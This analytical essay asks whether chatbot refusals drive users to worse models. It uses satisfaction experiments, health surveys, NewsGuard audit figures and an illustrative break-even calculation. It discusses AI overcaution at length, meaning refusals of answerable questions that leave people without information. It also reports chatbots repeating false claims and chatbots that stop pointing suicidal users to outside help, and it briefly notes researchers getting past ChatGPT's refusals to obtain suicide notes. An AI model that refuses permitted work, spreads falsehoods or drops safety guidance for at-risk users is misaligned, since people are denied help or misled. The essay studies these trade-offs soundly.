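Nobody seems to have measured how many people move to another model after a refusal. The closest evidence is an experiment on how refusals make people feel. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with answers displayed as if a chatbot were typing them. Some answers were correct and others contained invented facts. In four of the five groups, two or four of the replies stated that the system was unable to answer. The researchers call these refusals, but the only reasons any reply gave were missing or conflicting information, which would make them abstentions.

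On a five-point scale, people were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Satisfaction was about 0.75 points higher for correct answers than for invented ones, and about 1.9 points higher for answers of either kind than for refusals. Explaining a refusal raised its rating from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but made no reliable difference when there were four.

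Yet people who saw refusals didn't give the system a lower overall rating. This rating combined 13 items, including whether they intended to use the system in future. So annoyance at one refusal may not be enough to make people stop using a system. But the participants had no other system to switch to, and they hadn't chosen the questions, so they had little reason to keep looking for an answer.

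By contrast, people who strongly dislike uncertainty rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than systems that refused. They were also worse at telling correct answers from invented ones. If these people are the most likely to switch, those who look for a chatbot that refuses less often will also be the easiest for it to mislead.

Health surveys show why people use chatbots but provide only indirect evidence that people switch to them after a refusal. Kikuchi and colleagues asked US adults about eight possible reasons. Speed was the most common, at 28%, while 22% mentioned low cost and 18% used chatbots for subjects they were uncomfortable talking about. The list didn't include being refused an answer elsewhere. Use was more common among people with high incomes (48%) than low incomes (28%), so a lack of other sources is unlikely to be the main reason overall.

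In a survey by West Health and Gallup, 16% of recent users of AI for health said they had turned to it because they couldn't get access to a doctor or other provider, 14% because they couldn't pay for a visit, and 21% because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. The last reason is the closest thing to a refusal in these surveys, though it came from a person and not a chatbot.

According to OpenAI data reported by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, nearly 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours. This doesn't necessarily show that people turn to ChatGPT because they can't reach a doctor. A clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 64% of the hours between seven in the morning and eleven at night over a week, so the figure would be only slightly lower if people asked health questions evenly throughout their waking hours.

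EMARKETER's *Consumers turn to ChatGPT for health advice, but trust remains nascent* reports a survey of 803 Americans by Tebra, which sells software to medical practices. In it, 36% said they would be more comfortable asking ChatGPT about sexual health than asking their doctor. This shows that embarrassment can make people reluctant to ask a doctor, but not that anyone had refused to answer them. There seem to be no comparable figures for questions about drugs or reproductive health.

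Models whose makers have removed their safeguards are easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts more than 12,000 related repositories on one platform, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports thousands of downloads per model. Neither figure shows how many people came to these models after a refusal.

When a model refuses to answer, people can switch to another model, reword the question, search the web, ask someone they trust or give up. When Gizmodo tested several chatbots, many refused to give information that a simple Google search would find.

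### NewsGuard's figures for 2024 and 2025

NewsGuard's audits are among the few records of what happened as chatbots stopped declining questions. Each month it tested leading chatbots on ten false claims in the news, using the same neutral, leading and malicious prompt styles as in its Pravda audit (Euronews, 2025). The August figures come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the share of debunks in those months is calculated from the other two columns.

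| Month | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between the two Augusts, the share of replies without an answer fell by 31 percentage points, while false claims rose by 17 points and debunks by 14. If nothing else had changed, the chatbots would have got about 55% of the previously unanswered questions wrong (17 out of 31). In August 2024, they got about 26% of the questions they did answer wrong (18 out of 69). On that reading, they had been declining questions they were more likely to get wrong, which is a point in favour of declining.

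But NewsGuard uses new claims in each audit, developers had released new models, and more of the chatbots could search the web. The results also vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found false claims in 20% of replies, down from 28% in June. The rate then rose by 15 points in August, while the share of replies without an answer fell by only five points, so at most a third of the rise can have come from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined.

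According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 and refused to answer none. A year later, it repeated false claims almost half the time, an increase that a drop in refusals can't explain.

Whether the chatbots got better or worse over the year depends on how bad it is to give no answer. NewsGuard reported in the headline of its press release that the average fail rate had doubled. In the text, it also gave a broader fail rate that counts missing answers as failures, which fell from 49% to 35%. Neither measure is ideal, because a third of the questions were malicious and declining to write propaganda is not a failure. NewsGuard also groups refusals on sensitive subjects with cases where a chatbot explained that its training data ended too early.

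This evidence does not show where users went when a chatbot declined. By August 2025, none of the ten chatbots declined any of the questions, so refusals left no user dependent on a single model for these news stories. The choice of model still mattered, because Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its replies and Gemini in 17%, both far less often than Perplexity.

### Whether the substitute's answers are worse

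Chatbots' answers about contested health topics are often poor. *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* (Ticong, 2026) reports on an audit in BMJ Open that rated 49.6% of the answers from five chatbots as problematic. "Problematic" can mean misleading or incomplete, so the share of false answers may be lower. *Confident answers, shaky facts* (epocrates, 2026), a summary for doctors, lists performance supplements, nutrition and stem cell therapies among the high-risk subjects.

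The audit supports the idea that someone who looks for any chatbot that will answer may find a bad one. But it doesn't show that chatbots that answer more readily are worse than the other sources people would use. In the NPR and NewsGuard test of foreign propaganda, chatbots failed less often than search engines, so someone who turned to one of those chatbots after a refusal might well have been better informed than someone who used a search engine.

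In a data void, no model has the answer, so a substitute for a model that refuses is good only if its reply makes this clear. The parent who gets a refusal from one chatbot is better off if they then learn from another that only the seller has written about Ulvexa.

### Whether people can check

Most people who ask chatbots about health also have other sources. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which about 80% of US adults had asked a doctor or other professional for health information in the past year and about 30% had asked AI. Gallup found that 59% of recent users of AI for health used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% did so afterwards.

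People who have a doctor may still not check a particular answer with them, however. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that 58% of people followed up with a doctor after asking AI about their physical health, but only 42% did after asking about their mental health. The poll didn't cover why the others hadn't. Some may have had a minor problem that went away, and others may have checked the answer somewhere else.

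The links in an answer don't always support what it says. Huo mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the sources they cited. Mike Caulfield, the digital literacy expert, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, which he finds usually improves the answer. But if the chatbot only rereads the same seller's page, it hasn't checked the claim independently.

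A chatbot can also become someone's only source when no other source has refused to help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts kept turning down suggestions of outside help. Eight of the chatbots stopped making these suggestions after the first "no" in at least half of their conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first "no", whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always continued through all ten "no"s. The chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help kept talking to the user.

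The premises of the sole-source argument are hard to satisfy together. A user who can reach a reliable source can check the answer. If no reliable source exists, as with Ulvexa, the chatbots that refused were not withholding a helpful answer. The argument is strongest when reliable information exists but the user can't reach it because of cost, embarrassment, language or censorship.

A refusal can withhold useful information even in a complete data void. If the first chatbot had abstained and explained that only the seller had written about Ulvexa, the parent would have had a reason to doubt the second chatbot.

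### An illustrative calculation

How much switching would it take for refusals to do more harm than good? Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chatbot gives false answers to 10% of questions on some subject. If it refuses them instead, some users switch to a substitute model that is wrong 35% of the time, and everyone else finds an official source that is wrong 2% of the time. If *x* is the share who switch, the share of users who end up with a false answer is

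0.35*x* + 0.02(1 − *x*)

This is more than 10% when *x* is greater than (0.10 − 0.02)/(0.35 − 0.02), or about 24%. So if 30 users in 100 switched, refusing would lead to about 12 false answers instead of 10. If only ten switched, it would lead to about five.

None of these numbers was measured. The 10% and 35% happen to match Claude's rate and the average for all ten chatbots in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, but that audit included malicious questions and covered only ten claims. The break-even point also depends heavily on the assumptions.

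| Assumption | Chatbot wrong | Substitute wrong | False answers among those who don't switch | Refusing is worse above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 35% | 2% | 24% |
| More accurate chatbot | 5% | 35% | 2% | 9% |
| Better substitute | 10% | 15% | 2% | 62% |
| Everyone else gives up | 10% | 35% | 0% | 29% |
| Data void, no official source | 30% | 35% | 0% | 86% |

The more accurate a chatbot is, the fewer users have to switch to a substitute for its refusals to do harm. The argument against refusing is therefore strongest for very good models on well-documented subjects and weakest in a data void, where the chatbot might have been wrong nearly as often as its substitute. If the chatbot would have abstained in the void instead of guessing, however, its rate of false answers could be close to zero, and refusing would be worse than abstaining if even a few users switched.

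Counting only false answers overlooks the users who give up and get no answer. Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer 100 users, and 24 switch to another chatbot, 38 find the official source and 38 give up. About nine get a false answer, slightly fewer than if the first chatbot had answered, but only about 53 get a correct one, compared with 90 if it had. For someone who needs to know whether two medicines are safe together, having no answer may be nearly as dangerous as having a wrong one.

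### The case for refusing

A refusal that directs people to a good source can reduce false answers. In the original example, suppose 40% of users switch after a bare refusal, but only 15% do when the chatbot names and links to an official source. The share of false answers then falls from about 15% to 7%, which is better than if the chatbot had answered. Nobody has measured how much directing people to a source reduces switching, but the experiment would be straightforward and more useful than a satisfaction survey.

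A model that refuses to answer needs to point the user to a specific source. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) quotes a model that declined to predict voters' opinions and recommended "authoritative and nonpartisan sources" without naming any. Copilot's election refusals were a little more specific. They suggested Bing's search results, which are good enough for a question about polling hours but not for one about Ulvexa.

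Developers also have their models refuse questions for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A correct answer to a dangerous biology question can do more harm than a false one, so a count of false answers doesn't measure what Fable 5's screening is meant to prevent. In a study reported by PBS, researchers posing as teenagers got ChatGPT to write suicide notes, which were a problem for reasons other than factual error. The researchers also got around ChatGPT's refusals easily, so a refusal may fail to prevent such harm even if the user never turns to another model.

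Stanusch and colleagues found that chatbots could help produce political propaganda and could also make mistakes about voting. They argue for strict and consistent refusals on elections unless other safeguards work. Their case is stronger for requests to write propaganda than for questions about how to vote. A voter who can't get the registration deadline from Gemini may well ask ChatGPT, and a company can block requests for propaganda without blocking questions about voting.

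Microsoft adopted a narrower refusal after NPR told the company which queries Bing's AI summaries had failed on in NPR's test. Bing stopped showing summaries for those queries, so people who enter them now get the ordinary list of links and can still compare several sources.
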